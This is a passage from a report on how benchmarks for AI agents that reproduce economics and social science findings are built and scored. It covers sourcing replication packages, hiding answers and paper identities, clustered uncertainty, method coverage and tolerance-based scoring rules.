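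Marking schemes can combine the two approaches. On worked problems, Lu and colleagues give 40 percent of the credit for accurate reasoning, 30 percent for complete steps and 30 percent for the final answer. GPT-5 marks each solution three times, and the lowest score counts. A solution with accurate reasoning, complete steps and a wrong answer can still earn 70 percent, which makes sense for teaching but is generous when someone needs to use the answer.

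### What a good exercise leaves out

Teachers want exercises that practice a particular skill and are quick to mark, so they tend to write questions with one answer. Lu and colleagues explicitly require each of their research-level problems to have exactly one well-defined solution. Most exercises also belong to a chapter or a week of a course, so students know which method to use. An agent can then get the right answer without recognizing why that method suits the data.

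Some instructors ask students to take a problem from raw data to a conclusion they can defend. But according to *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), most assignments in notebooks (documents that mix code, output and text) consist of separate steps with predictable outputs. Automatic marking handles such steps well.

Starting from the teacher's clean data makes an exercise even easier, because it skips building the dataset, the stage that gave the human analysts in Miske and colleagues' study the most trouble. The Toronto projects include this stage, but a model that can choose its data can avoid the hardest parts, whereas a researcher with a question to answer usually has to use whatever data exist. Alexander's models could use almost any dataset, yet six datasets account for 72 of the 136 final projects that downloaded data. GPT-6 Sol used the same earthquake catalogue in 10 of its 21 such projects.

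Solutions to coursework also circulate online, so a model may have seen them in training. *JuICe* (2019) found 13,905 assignment notebooks on GitHub, with several students' submissions for the same assignment. *Training and Evaluating a Jupyter Notebook Data Science Assistant* (2022) drew 1,119 test problems from 306 course notebooks, and only about a third of the problems depended on a data file. Zhu and colleagues tried to reduce the problem of memorized answers by altering questions that two older models had both answered correctly. They kept an altered question if at least one of the models then failed it or an expert approved it. This makes memorized answers less useful, but it also makes the test harder for models that can do the statistics without having seen the answers.

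Coursework that involves real data is scarce. The Hong Kong course yielded 18 exercises, and the 207 tasks in StatLLM share 65 datasets. StatEval is far larger because it uses no data, and many of StatABench's data questions came from a language model. In the Toronto study, the top two models were about one point apart out of 45, on five projects per model. Hughes and Alexander therefore did not compare the models statistically, and they advise against reading the scores as a definitive ranking.

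## How are published replication packages turned into test items?

Replication packages are far more plentiful than exercises with real data, but authors create them to document a paper, so someone has to turn them into questions. InferenceNet (Infernet on some of its pages), the successor to the Hong Kong study, has by its own account done this for more published results than any other project. Its collection contains 2,482 triples, each consisting of a task description, the data published with an article and the authors' code. They come from 36 journals in economics, finance, accounting, management, operations research and information systems, mainly from 2022 to 2025. The test is a fixed set of 1,000 tasks, all from Stata packages, covering 286 articles in 15 journals.

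### Choosing the papers

InferenceNet's builders started from a list of leading journals, whereas Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) searched by subject for *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*. They entered 13 subjects, such as polarization and misinformation, into the search engine Semantic Scholar, mostly limited the results to the *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* families of journals, and kept the top 25 for each subject. A language model looked for papers that gave the location of their data and code, and the researchers then checked the repositories by hand. They dropped papers without usable data or code, papers with code in languages other than R, Python or Stata, and papers whose code could not regenerate at least two of their main tables or figures. The searches would have produced about 325 candidates, of which 54 remained. The resulting test set, SocSci-Repro-Bench,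 has 221 tasks.

It takes less work to start from papers that someone has already checked. Kohler and colleagues took their 48 papers from the Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who review replication packages, run the code step by step and discuss problems with the authors. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 120 questions about 73 papers that three earlier political science studies had reanalyzed. It includes only papers with a clear and defensible research design and enough documentation to reconstruct the analysis.

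Most benchmark builders avoid papers that don't reproduce, but *REPRO-Bench* (2025) deliberately includes some. Agents have to judge whether a paper is reproducible. The reference answer comes from a public report by social scientists who investigated the paper.

### Checking the data and running the code

The next step is to check whether the data are complete and publicly available. *NatureBench* (2026), which tests agents on papers from the *Nature* journals, requires that anyone can get the data without an application or a login, that the files match the version used in the paper, and that they do not exceed 50 gigabytes. Because acquiring data takes a lot of work, the builders first recheck every paper that passed the filter to find any that should have failed.

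A builder who wants to host copies of the data also needs permission to redistribute them, not just to download them. InferenceNet hosts its research data in a public repository, but users must accept its conditions and share their contact details before opening the files.

Some packages contain only part of the data. Kohler and colleagues have a language model read the README and the list of files, choose the least processed data that would suffice, and judge whether anything is missing. They skip papers with no usable data but keep those with partial data, so an agent may be unable to fill in some cells. Alizadeh and colleagues make missing data part of the test, and "No Data" is the correct answer to ten of their 221 tasks. One paper in their test studies people who cheat on surveys, and its repository has the German sample but not the American one. The correct answer for the share of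 German respondents who cheated at least once is 0.236, and for American respondents it is "No Data".

The builder then runs the authors' code to see whether it still produces the published numbers. Alizadeh and colleagues did this by hand three times per paper and kept only results that matched the paper every time. Skipping this step risks including results that the code does not reproduce. *ReproBridge* (2026), a test set based on machine-learning papers, checked 1,463 published results and obtained compatible numbers for 70 percent of them.

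### From a printed number to a task

Suppose the tutoring study from the start of this report had appeared in a journal, and column 2 of its Table 2 printed a coefficient of 6.00 with a standard error of 1.53. According to the README, a file called *analysis.do* produces Table 2. The builder opens that file and finds the Stata command

`regress score tutored i.school`

where `i.school` adds the school fixed effects. The builder runs the command, confirms that it prints 6.00 and 1.53, and writes a task that leads to the same numbers.

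Real packages are harder to trace because a command often depends on lines in other files. For example, a cleaning script might drop every pupil who missed more than ten days of school, and nothing in the regression command would show it. A builder who overlooked that line would write instructions that lead to a different number, and an agent that followed them correctly would get no credit.

InferenceNet stores each task as a row in a spreadsheet. The tutoring task might look like this:

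| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Target variable | score |
| Explanatory variable | tutored |
| Control variables | none |
| Data source | the pupil data file |
| Econometric method | OLS |
| Task requirements | add school fixed effects, report ordinary standard errors |
| Expected answer | coefficient 6.00, standard error 1.53, p-value 0.01 |
| Journal and article | the published study |
| Task location | Table 2, column 2 |
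| Tags | fixed effects |
| Programming language | Stata |

The first six fields closely follow the slots in Chen and colleagues' prompt template, so InferenceNet's agents also receive most of the specification. Sawarni and colleagues instead give the agent a question in plain English, a data file and a description of the columns, and the agent has to work out the research design itself. They used AI to write a new script for each question as the reference answer, whereas InferenceNet collects the original authors' code.

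Some builders take the numbers from the paper's pages. Kohler and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to extract 14,214 cells from page images of 222 tables. They checked 24 tables by hand and found occasional errors in the second or third decimal place, all in tables that were printed sideways or ran over several pages. If the model misreads a coefficient of 0.12 as 0.13, the reference answer is 8 percent too high, and an agent with the right number would fail a test with a 1 percent tolerance.

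Tasks can require answers other than a coefficient. Of the 221 tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench, 89 require a point estimate and 87 require the agent to interpret a plot, for example by naming the measure with the highest coefficient. Another 29 are yes-or-no questions, which an agent can get right half the time by guessing. In six, the agent only has to identify a feature of a plot, such as the label on its vertical axis. An overall score therefore mixes tasks of very different difficulty.

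### Hiding the answer and the paper

The agent's task determines what the builder has to remove. An agent that reruns the authors' code needs the code but must not see its output, so Alizadeh and colleagues deleted result files and preregistration documents from the packages. An agent that writes its own analysis must not see the code either. Kohler and colleagues blanked out the results tables and checked each run for forbidden files and web addresses.

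InferenceNet's tasks consist of a specification and the source data, and the agent writes the code. The expected answer is in a column of the same spreadsheet as the question, so anyone who runs the test has to hide that column from the agent. The columns with the journal and article title should also stay out of the prompt, since a model could use them to recall the published results.

To hide which paper each package came from, three research assistants searched all 54 SocSci-Repro-Bench packages for names and titles. Alizadeh and colleagues then gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the original papers and had it search the packages again. It found authors' names in folder paths, links to personal repositories and identifying file names, all of which the assistants had missed. The researchers replaced these by hand and updated the scripts that referred to them.

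Alizadeh and colleagues also measured the effect of anonymizing the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench, an older test of rerunning code. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent got every task right when they could see titles and authors' names. Without that information, Claude Code scored 88.9 percent and Codex 76.5 percent. The researchers conclude that the original scores partly reflect answers the agents retrieved or inferred from the names. That is plausible, but broken scripts may also have lowered the anonymized scores. Changing names inside a package can break its scripts, and Codex gave no answer on 16.7 percent of the anonymized tasks, compared with none before.

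### What changed between InferenceNet's releases

InferenceNet revised its collection during 2026. The descriptions it published in July and October differ in several ways:

| | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Triples in the full collection | 2,644 | 2,482 |
| Journals in the full collection | 36 | 36 |
| Tasks in the fixed set | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Journals in the fixed set | 10 | 15 |
| Articles in the fixed set | not given | 286 |
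| Tags and programming language | not listed | listed |

InferenceNet doesn't explain why it removed 162 triples or why the fixed set now covers five more journals. The current task file is called *1000_new.csv*, which suggests that the builders replaced at least some of the tasks. If so, scores from July and October come from different tests, even though both have 1,000 tasks. The project's website, *Can AI reproduce an empirical finding?*, now reports its figures for one numbered version of the task list, which solves this problem for later results.

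The website's leaderboard includes single-pass runs, in which a model writes its code once, and runs in DeepAgents, a scaffold that lets a model run its code and revise it. It also includes an independent run labeled DSH. Comparing a single-pass run with a DeepAgents run shows the value of error feedback only if both use the same model. The strongest baseline on CamoAiLab's older leaderboard was a version of Codex that is no longer publicly available, so outsiders cannot repeat that run.

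### Why 1,000 tasks are not 1,000 independent tests

The 1,000 tasks come from 286 articles, or about 3.5 per article. Tasks from the same article usually share a dataset, variable names and cleaning steps, and two of them may come from neighboring columns of one table that differ by a single control variable. An agent that misreads the data file will probably get all of that article's tasks wrong. This makes the average score less certain than it would be with 1,000 independent tasks.

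Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to AI tests. With groups of equal size, it is approximately

*design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ*

Here *m* is the number of tasks per article, and ρ (rho) is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between articles rather than within them. If ρ is 0, an agent's score on one task doesn't help predict its scores on other tasks from the same article. If ρ is 1, an agent gets all of an article's tasks right or all wrong.

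If ρ is 0.5 and there are 3.5 tasks per article, the design effect is 1 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 2.25, so the 1,000 tasks carry as much information as 1,000 / 2.25, or about 444, independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of 1.5, the square root of 2.25. For an agent that scores 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error widens from 3.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent tasks |
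|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.13 | 889 |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 444 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 286 |

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, but results from SocSci-Repro-Bench give some idea of what is realistic. The benchmark has about four tasks per paper, and Alizadeh and colleagues report both the share of tasks each agent got right and the share of papers on which it got every task right. Codex got 62.1 percent of tasks right. If its successes had been independent, it would have had perfect scores on about 14 percent of papers, but it had them on 35.8 percent. Claude Code got 93.4 percent of tasks right, which under independence implies perfect scores on about 76 percent of papers, and it had them on 78.0 percent. With these figures, a beta-binomial model, which is standard for grouped yes-or-no results, gives a ρ of roughly 0.4 for Codex and 0.05 for Claude Code.

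The amount of clustering depends on the agent as well as the test. Codex often failed because it could not install a missing software package or fix a file path, which can make it fail every task from a paper. Claude Code overcame those problems, and its remaining errors mostly each affected only one task. InferenceNet's agents write their own code, so their ρ could be quite different.

The formula also assumes that every article supplies about the same number of tasks. The average is a reasonable approximation when the numbers differ a little, but if a few articles supplied dozens of tasks each, more information would be lost.

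Researchers who have the individual results can avoid these approximations by calculating clustered standard errors. Miller (2024) did this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for three popular language-model tests with related questions. They were between 1.10 and 3.05 times as large as the ordinary standard errors. A ratio of 3.05 is a design effect of about 9, so nine questions on that test gave about as much information as one independent question. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions, and InferenceNet now does this.

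When two agents attempt the same tasks, Miller advises comparing them task by task. Some tasks are hard for both, so subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each task removes much of that shared variation. The differences can still cluster by article, so their standard error needs the same adjustment.

Builders would do better to look for more articles before taking more estimates from each one. If ρ is 0.5, one task from each of 500 articles would be more informative than InferenceNet's 1,000 tasks from 286 articles.

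### What the filters leave out

Each construction step removes papers. *ReproBridge* started with 742 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had singled out in 2026. Only 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. *ReproBridge* drew 50 of these at random and dropped 14 because materials were unavailable, the computation was too demanding, or the work needed access to a closed AI model. At that rate, about 23 percent of the 742 would have passed every filter. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) examined 1,372 papers from ten years of a major software engineering conference. Of these, 287 had no link to a replication package, another 144 had links that didn't work, and 796 had an accessible package with something to run.

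The papers that remain are not a random sample. Studies based on tax records, medical files or company data often drop out because their authors aren't allowed to share the data. Studies with very large datasets, incomplete documentation or code that runs only on the author's computer often drop out too. Requiring a clear and defensible design, as Sawarni and colleagues did, also removes papers whose methods a competent analyst would struggle to work out.

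Filtering is useful because an agent that fails to produce a published number may have done nothing wrong if the authors' own code can't produce it either. But filtering also changes what a score means. Alizadeh and colleagues say their scores apply only to complete packages with working code and probably overestimate how well agents would do in ordinary research.

The difference could be large. Miske and colleagues obtained data for only 24 percent of the papers they examined. An agent that reproduces 90 percent of papers with open data and working code would reproduce about 22 percent of those papers, even if the code worked for every paper with data. It might recover a few more by rebuilding datasets from their original sources, but a test made only of working packages can't measure that ability. The gap is probably smaller for recent papers, since more journals now require data sharing.

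Builders could make scores easier to interpret by publishing how many papers they dropped at each step and why, as *ReproBridge* does. InferenceNet's data card gives the size of the full collection and of the fixed set, but not how many articles the builders considered, how many failed for lack of data or working code, or how they chose the 1,000 tasks.

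## Which research methods do the test sets cover?

A test set inherits its methods from its sources. Coursework follows a syllabus, and published papers reflect the habits of the journals they appeared in. The two halves of the test that Chen and colleagues built contain these tasks:

| Method | Coursework | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 8 (44%) | 23 (51%) |
| Propensity score | 2 (11%) | 6 (13%) |
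| Instrumental variables | 2 (11%) | 8 (18%) |
| Difference-in-differences | 2 (11%) | 3 (7%) |
| Regression discontinuity | 4 (22%) | 5 (11%) |
| Total | 18 | 45 |

InferenceNet sorts its 1,000 tasks into OLS, DiD, IV, RDD and "others", so propensity score methods no longer have their own class. Its data card shows each class's share only in a chart. The journals that supply the most tasks are *Management Science*, the *Journal of Economic History*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Law and Economics* and the *Journal of Financial Economics*, which are not a typical cross-section of economics.

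A test set's mix of methods can depend almost entirely on its sources. The 120 questions that Sawarni and colleagues took from political science papers consist of 62 on DiD, 39 on RDD and 19 on IV, because they drew on three earlier studies, each of which reanalyzed papers using one of these designs. None of the 120 relies on control variables alone to make treated and untreated people comparable, so they added 54 questions from three textbooks, and 40 of those questions use this approach. An agent's score on this approach, one of the most common kinds of analysis, therefore comes entirely from textbook examples, which are probably easier than research papers and more common in the models' training data.

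### Results by method

For each method, Chen and colleagues report the percentage of runs that achieved partial replication (gaps below 5 percent). Multiplying these percentages by the number of runs gives the counts.

| Method | Specialized agent, coursework | General agent, coursework | Specialized agent, papers | General agent, papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 12 of 24 (50%) | 19 of 40 (48%) | 29 of 69 (42%) | 29 of 69 (42%) |
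| Propensity score | 2 of 6 (33%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 14 of 18 (78%) | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| IV | 6 of 6 (100%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| DiD | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 9 (33%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| RDD | 10 of 12 (83%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |
| All | 32 of 54 (59%) | 30 of 90 (33%) | 51 of 135 (38%) | 48 of 135 (36%) |

The specialized agent's success rate on instrumental variables falls from 100 percent on coursework to 12.5 percent on papers, but both figures are very uncertain. The 100 percent comes from six runs of two exercises. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well) would be 54 to 100 percent. But runs of the same exercise tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would effectively be only two observations, and the interval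 would be 16 to 100 percent.

The 12.5 percent comes from three successes in 24 runs. If the runs are independent, the confidence interval is 3 to 32 percent. If all three successes were on the same paper task, the agent solved one task out of eight, and the interval widens to between 0.3 and 53 percent. IV tasks from papers are probably harder than those from the course, but ten tasks are too few to measure by how much.

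Chen and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their discussion that the agent does worse on complex methods like DiD and RDD than on simpler ones such as OLS and IV. On the papers, IV had the lowest success rate of all five methods, and on the coursework, RDD had the second highest. Across the papers and coursework combined, the agent succeeded in 9 of 30 IV runs and 12 of 27 RDD runs.

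The general agent succeeded in none of its 35 RDD runs. The specialized agent succeeded in 10 of 12 on the coursework but only 2 of 15 on the papers. An RDD estimate depends on technical choices, such as how close to the cut-off a pupil must be to be included and how much weight the closest pupils get. As with standard errors, the specialized agent's library may follow the course's conventions on these choices but not the papers'.

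The method is only one of the things that make a task hard. On the papers, the specialized agent succeeded in 20 of 72 runs (28 percent) on tasks with fixed effects and 31 of 63 (49 percent) on tasks without them. It also did better on tasks with data processing (48 percent) than on those without it (27 percent), although the extra work can hardly make a task easier. With so few tasks, the success rate for a label like "data processing" or "IV" also reflects whatever else its tasks happen to have in common.

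### Comparison with published economics

Two studies counted how often economists use four of the main designs for estimating causal effects: DiD, IV, RDD and the randomized trial, in which the researcher assigns treatment by lottery. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, in *Methods Matter*, found 684 eligible articles using at least one of these designs in the 2015 and 2018 issues of 25 leading journals. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *Causal Claims in Economics*, used a language model to classify 44,852 working papers from two large research networks. Among the papers from 2023, 20.3 percent used DiD, 8.0 percent randomized trials, 7.6 percent IV and 2.5 percent RDD.

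Neither set of figures covers OLS, so the comparison below shows only the split among the four designs. Some papers use more than one design.

| Source | DiD | IV | RDD | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles in 25 journals, 2015 and 2018 | 32% | 37% | 11% | 19% |
| Working papers, 2023 | 53% | 20% | 7% | 21% |
| Chen and colleagues, coursework | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues, papers | 19% | 50% | 31% | 0% |
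| Sawarni and colleagues | 50% | 16% | 33% | 1% |

Regression discontinuity designs make up a third to a half of the test tasks but about a tenth of the published work. Randomized trials make up about a fifth of the published work and are almost absent from the tests. This gap may be smaller than it looks, because researchers usually analyze trials with OLS, and Chen and colleagues would have counted any such task under OLS. Sawarni and colleagues include a single trial, mainly for completeness, since random assignment settles most of the design questions their test covers.

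The Hong Kong study should include more difference-in-differences (DiD) tasks. It has only five across both halves, and so has less evidence on DiD than on any other design. DiD was the most common of the four designs in the 2023 working papers, and *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) found that it accounts for most of the growth of such methods in finance and macroeconomics. AI systems seem to favor it even more than human researchers do. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) classified 74 percent of AI-generated economics papers as DiD, against 24 percent of human ones.

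### What is rare or missing

Much of economics uses none of these designs. Goldsmith-Pinkham searched about 44,000 working papers and journal articles for the names of experimental methods and quasi-experimental ones such as DiD, IV and RDD. In 2024, 63 percent of papers in applied microeconomics, which studies people, households and firms, mentioned at least one. The share was 47 percent in finance and 39 percent in macroeconomics and other fields. Some papers mention a method without using it, so the shares that use one are probably lower.

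Structural models are one of the main alternatives. In a structural study of tutoring, researchers would write equations for how families decide whether to pay for it, estimate the numbers in those equations from data, and predict what would happen if the state paid half the cost. Five percent of the human papers in *The Ideation Bottleneck* used such models. Structural models are hard to turn into test items because the estimates often come from a long numerical search whose result can vary slightly with its starting point.

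Chen and colleagues' five task categories also don't include one for analyzing time series, such as monthly inflation figures, even though their specialized agent has planning templates for it.

The tests also supply numbers in tables, whereas many economists now work with text. In their literature review, Chen and colleagues write that researchers in business and economics use language models mainly to analyze text, for example to score companies' websites on environmental policy. Their test has no text analysis tasks.

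Few tests include finding the data. The Toronto student projects and *ReplicatorBench* (2026) do. In *ReplicatorBench*, agents retrieve data for a new test of a published claim, run the analysis and interpret the result. It extends beyond economics to the behavioral sciences, but it has only 19 studies. Human replicators had already worked on the same claims, and their conclusions serve as the reference.

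A test can cover a wider range of research if it doesn't require any calculation. *InterveneBench* (2026) draws on 744 social science studies in nine policy areas, including health, education and the environment. It also covers synthetic control, a method that compares a treated place with a weighted average of untreated ones. But the models only propose a study design, which is scored with a rubric on how well it matches the original, so a high score doesn't show that a model could carry out the study.

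### Programming languages

The languages of the reference solutions also vary by source. Most of the tasks from economics papers come with Stata code, while the reference scripts of Sawarni and colleagues are in Python or R. Few solutions are therefore in MATLAB, Julia or Fortran, which economists often use for structural models, so the narrow range of languages also limits the range of methods to some extent.

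An agent doesn't have to use the reference solution's programming language, but its choice can affect which methods it gets right. The smoking exercise calls for a regression that includes the propensity score. According to Chen and colleagues, Stata has no built-in command for this, and GPT-4o's Stata script instead used propensity score matching, which pairs smokers with non-smokers who have similar scores. The script estimated an effect of −218.9 grams, which differs from the reference value of −207.7 by 5.4 percent, just outside the tolerance for a partial match.

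A second task on smoking asks for matching, which Stata does have built in, and GPT-4o's Stata code for it was short and simple. In Python, GPT-4o had to program the method itself, and it calculated the average effect on the mothers who smoked but labeled it the average effect for all mothers. An agent's score on propensity score methods therefore depends partly on which built-in commands its programming language has.

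### How the mix changes the overall score

An overall score is a weighted average of the scores on each method:

*overall score = sum of (share of tasks using the method × success rate on the method)*

A method's share of the test set can greatly affect the overall gap between two agents. On the coursework, the specialized agent leads the general agent by 26 points. RDD makes up 22 percent of the exercises, and the gap there is 83 points, so RDD contributes about 18 of the 26 points (0.22 × 83).

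Suppose instead that RDD made up 5 percent of the exercises, which is still more than its share of the 2023 working papers, and the other methods kept their proportions to one another. Without RDD, the specialized agent succeeded in 22 of 42 runs (52.4 percent) and the general agent in 30 of 70 (42.9 percent). The new scores are

*specialized agent: 0.05 × 83.3 + 0.95 × 52.4 = 53.9 percent*

*general agent: 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 42.9 = 40.7 percent*

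The lead falls by half, to 13 points, although neither agent has changed.

A different mix of methods can reverse a ranking. On the papers, the two agents did equally well on OLS. In a test that was half OLS and half IV, the general agent would beat the specialized agent 31 percent to 27 percent. With DiD in place of IV, the specialized agent would win 38 percent to 27 percent.

The mix of methods does not explain why the specialized agent scored 59 percent on coursework but only 38 percent on papers. Weighting its coursework success rate for each method by that method's share of the papers still gives 59 percent. The papers must be harder for other reasons, such as the number of fixed effects or the difference in software.

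These calculations are only as reliable as the success rates they use. In the half-DiD example, half of each agent's score comes from nine runs of three tasks. Weighting also can't produce a score for a method that the test omits. In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, a quarter of the human papers used structural estimation or a mixed or unclassified approach. If an agent scored 40 percent on the other three quarters, its score on the whole collection could be anywhere from 30 percent, if it failed every remaining paper, to 55 percent, if it got them all right.

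## How is an answer scored against the reference?

A success rate depends on what counts as success. The rates by method above treat an answer as correct if its coefficient and standard error are both within 5 percent of the reference, and other rules would give the same answers quite different scores. The exercise on smoking during pregnancy shows how different. Its reference answer is an effect of −207.7272 grams on birth weight, with a standard error of 5.508, and Chen and colleagues report four other answers to it:

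| Label | Coefficient | Standard error | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent | −207.8559 | 5.4845 | the requested method |
| Variant | −212.9892 | 5.071 | the requested method, with the mothers' other characteristics added to the final regression |
| Matching | −218.9029 | 7.5627 | a one-shot Stata script that used propensity score matching instead |
| Split sample | −103.7577 | 15.8834 | the general agent, which set aside part of the data for testing |

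The variant is a legitimate answer because the instructions list 19 characteristics to control for without saying whether they belong in the final regression. Chen and colleagues call the matching estimate unreliable because the script used the wrong method, even though the estimate is close to the reference. A good scoring rule would therefore accept the specialized agent's answer and the variant, and reject the other two.

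### The numerical rules

In the formulas below, *b*, *s* and *p* are the reference coefficient, standard error and p-value, and *b′*, *s′* and *p′* are the agent's.

Sign agreement, the loosest rule, requires only that *b* and *b′* are both positive or both negative. All four answers pass. An agent can do fairly well on this rule without any analysis. Kohler and colleagues calculate that always guessing "positive" would give the right sign for 68 percent of the coefficients in their papers.

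Researchers who repeat a study on new data often add a second condition. In *ReplicatorBench*, for example, a replication can count as successful if the effect is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. This test is reasonable for new data, where an exact match would be a coincidence, but too lenient when both analysts have the same file. The split-sample estimate is 6.5 standard errors from zero, so it would pass easily even though it is half the correct size.

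Chen and colleagues' two standards are much stricter:

*perfect replication: |b′ − b| / |b| < 1%, |s′ − s| / s < 1% and |p′ − p| < 0.01*

*partial replication: |b′ − b| / |b| < 5% and |s′ − s| / s < 5%*

Chen and colleagues measure the p-value gap as a plain difference, not a percentage. This condition has no effect in the smoking exercise, because all the p-values are practically zero. In other tasks, it can miss a difference in significance. For example, p-values of 0.045 and 0.054 count as a match, although only the first is below the conventional 0.05 threshold. The researchers therefore also count how often an answer has the right level of significance. On the papers, the specialized agent managed this in 70 percent of the runs that had a p-value to compare. Its rate of perfect replication was 27 percent.

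Kohler and colleagues give each number in a table a letter grade:

| Grade | Gap from the original number | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A | below 2% | 5 |
| B | 2% to below 20% | 4 |
| C | 20% to below 40% | 3 |
| D | 40% to below 60% | 2 |
| E | 60% or more, or the wrong sign | 1 |
| F | no number | 0 |

They average the points across a table and convert the average back to a letter, so an average from 3.5 to just under 4.5 is a B. A paper's grade is the average across its tables.

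Kohler and colleagues also measure how far a coefficient is from the original in units of the original standard error:

*distance = |b′ − b| / s*

They report how many coefficients have a distance of at most 1.96 and so fall inside the 95 percent confidence interval around the published estimate.

The four answers score as follows:

| | Specialized agent | Variant | Matching | Split sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
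| Correct sign | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Coefficient gap | 0.06% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 50% |
| Standard-error gap | 0.4% | 7.9% | 37% | 188% |
| Chen and colleagues' standard | perfect | neither | neither | neither |
| Grade for the coefficient | A | B | B | D |
| Grade for the standard error | A | B | C | E |
| Distance in standard errors | 0.02 | 0.96 | 2.03 | 18.9 |

The variant, which Chen and colleagues allow, misses partial replication only because of its standard error. Adding controls that help explain birth weight normally makes the standard error smaller, so the variant fails because of a legitimate choice.

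The letter grades don't distinguish the variant from the matching answer, because both coefficients get a B. If the coefficient and standard error form a two-cell table, the variant averages 4 points and the matching answer 3.5, which is still a B. Adding the p-value as a third cell raises the split-sample answer from a D to a C, because its p-value matches.

The distance rule is the only one of these rules that accepts the variant and rejects the matching answer, partly by luck. Its cut-off is 1.96 × 5.508 = 10.8 grams, and the matching answer falls outside it by 0.4 grams, so a slightly different sample of mothers could have put it inside.

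Distance also becomes very lenient when the reference is imprecise. In the tutoring example, the coefficient was 6 with a standard error of 1.53, so any answer between 3 and 9 would be within 1.96 standard errors. A 5 percent tolerance would accept only answers between 5.7 and 6.3. But the agent and the expert analyzed the same sample, so sampling error can't explain a gap between their estimates. A short distance means that the two estimates would lead most readers to a similar conclusion, although the analyses behind them may differ.

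### How much does the tolerance matter?

Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but moving it often changes relatively few verdicts. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) scored 96 runs with a set tolerance for each task. Doubling the tolerances left 92 percent of the verdicts unchanged, and halving them left 88 percent unchanged.

In the Hong Kong study, widening the tolerance affects standard errors more than coefficients. On the papers, widening it from 1 to 10 percent raises the specialized agent's share of matching coefficients only from 47 to 57 percent, because most coefficients are either almost exact or far off. The same change raises its share of matching standard errors from 25 to 44 percent. Programs differ in how they calculate standard errors, so a wider tolerance for them than for coefficients would be sensible.

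Rounding can also make a narrow tolerance unfair. If a journal prints 0.12 and the unrounded estimate is 0.1249, an agent that correctly reports 0.1249 is 4 percent away from the printed number and fails a 1 percent tolerance. Kohler and colleagues avoid this by rounding the agent's numbers to as many digits as the paper prints.

### Small numbers and different units

A percentage gap is the difference divided by the reference, so it grows very large when the reference is close to zero. The tutoring regression without school fixed effects gave a coefficient of −0.5 with a standard error of 4.75. An agent that reported +0.5 would have the wrong sign and a gap of 200 percent, even though the two estimates are only 0.2 standard errors apart and the data are too noisy to show whether the effect is positive or negative.

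When the original value is between −0.001 and 0.001, Kohler and colleagues grade the plain difference instead of the percentage difference. A difference below 0.002 gets an A, one below 0.02 gets a B, and so on, though a wrong sign still gets an E. This prevents enormous percentages but makes the grade depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a paper finds that each extra dollar of spending raises a test score by 0.0005 points, and an agent reports 0.0015. The difference is 0.001, so the agent gets an A for an estimate three times the original. If the paper had measured spending in thousands of dollars, the numbers would be 0.5 and 1.5, and the same error would get an E.

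Different units can also make a correct answer look wrong. An agent that measured birth weight in kilograms instead of grams would report −0.2077 for the smoking exercise, a gap of 99.9 percent. Kohler and colleagues' grading can rescale an answer that appears to be off by a power of ten, which would correct this case but also hides real mistakes of that size. Rescaling doesn't help with pounds and ounces, or with months and years. It also seems to apply only to the grades and not to the distances in standard errors, because Kohler and colleagues attribute most of the very large distances to units, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the dataset.

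Builders could avoid much of this trouble by stating the unit in the instructions. They could also compare the ratio of the coefficient to its standard error, which is −37.7 for the reference answer in either grams or kilograms.

### Runs that produce no answer

On the published papers, Chen and colleagues report a median coefficient error of 0.00 percent for the one-shot Stata scripts and 0.40 percent for the specialized agent. Crashed runs have no coefficient, so the median excludes them. Because 110 of the 180 Stata runs crashed, comparing only the medians makes the Stata scripts look better than they are.

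The median errors probably exclude answers with the wrong sign as well as crashed runs. On the coursework, the general agent finished 89 runs, and 39 of them had a coefficient within 10 percent of the reference. The median error of all 89 must therefore be above 10 percent, but the reported figure is 5.15 percent. That figure is possible if the median covers only the 67 runs with the correct sign. Three other medians in the study conflict with the counts in the same way, and the same explanation fits them.

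Counting every run changes the comparison completely:

| Published papers | One-shot Stata | Specialized agent |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 180 | 135 |
| Finished | 70 | 126 |
| Coefficient within 1% | 34 | 63 |
| Coefficient within 10% | 44 | 77 |
| Reported median error | 0.00% | 0.40% |
| Median if a crash counts as the worst result | no answer | between 1% and 10% |

Selection makes the distortion worse, because the median for a system that often crashes probably covers mainly easy tasks, while the median for a system that finishes everything also covers the hard ones. Galiani and colleagues distinguish silent failures from loud ones, and an error measured over finished runs covers only the silent ones. This error measure still helps readers judge how far to trust a finished result, as long as the completion rate appears next to it. CamoAiLab's older leaderboard lists error and completion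 rate separately, with sign agreement as a third measure.

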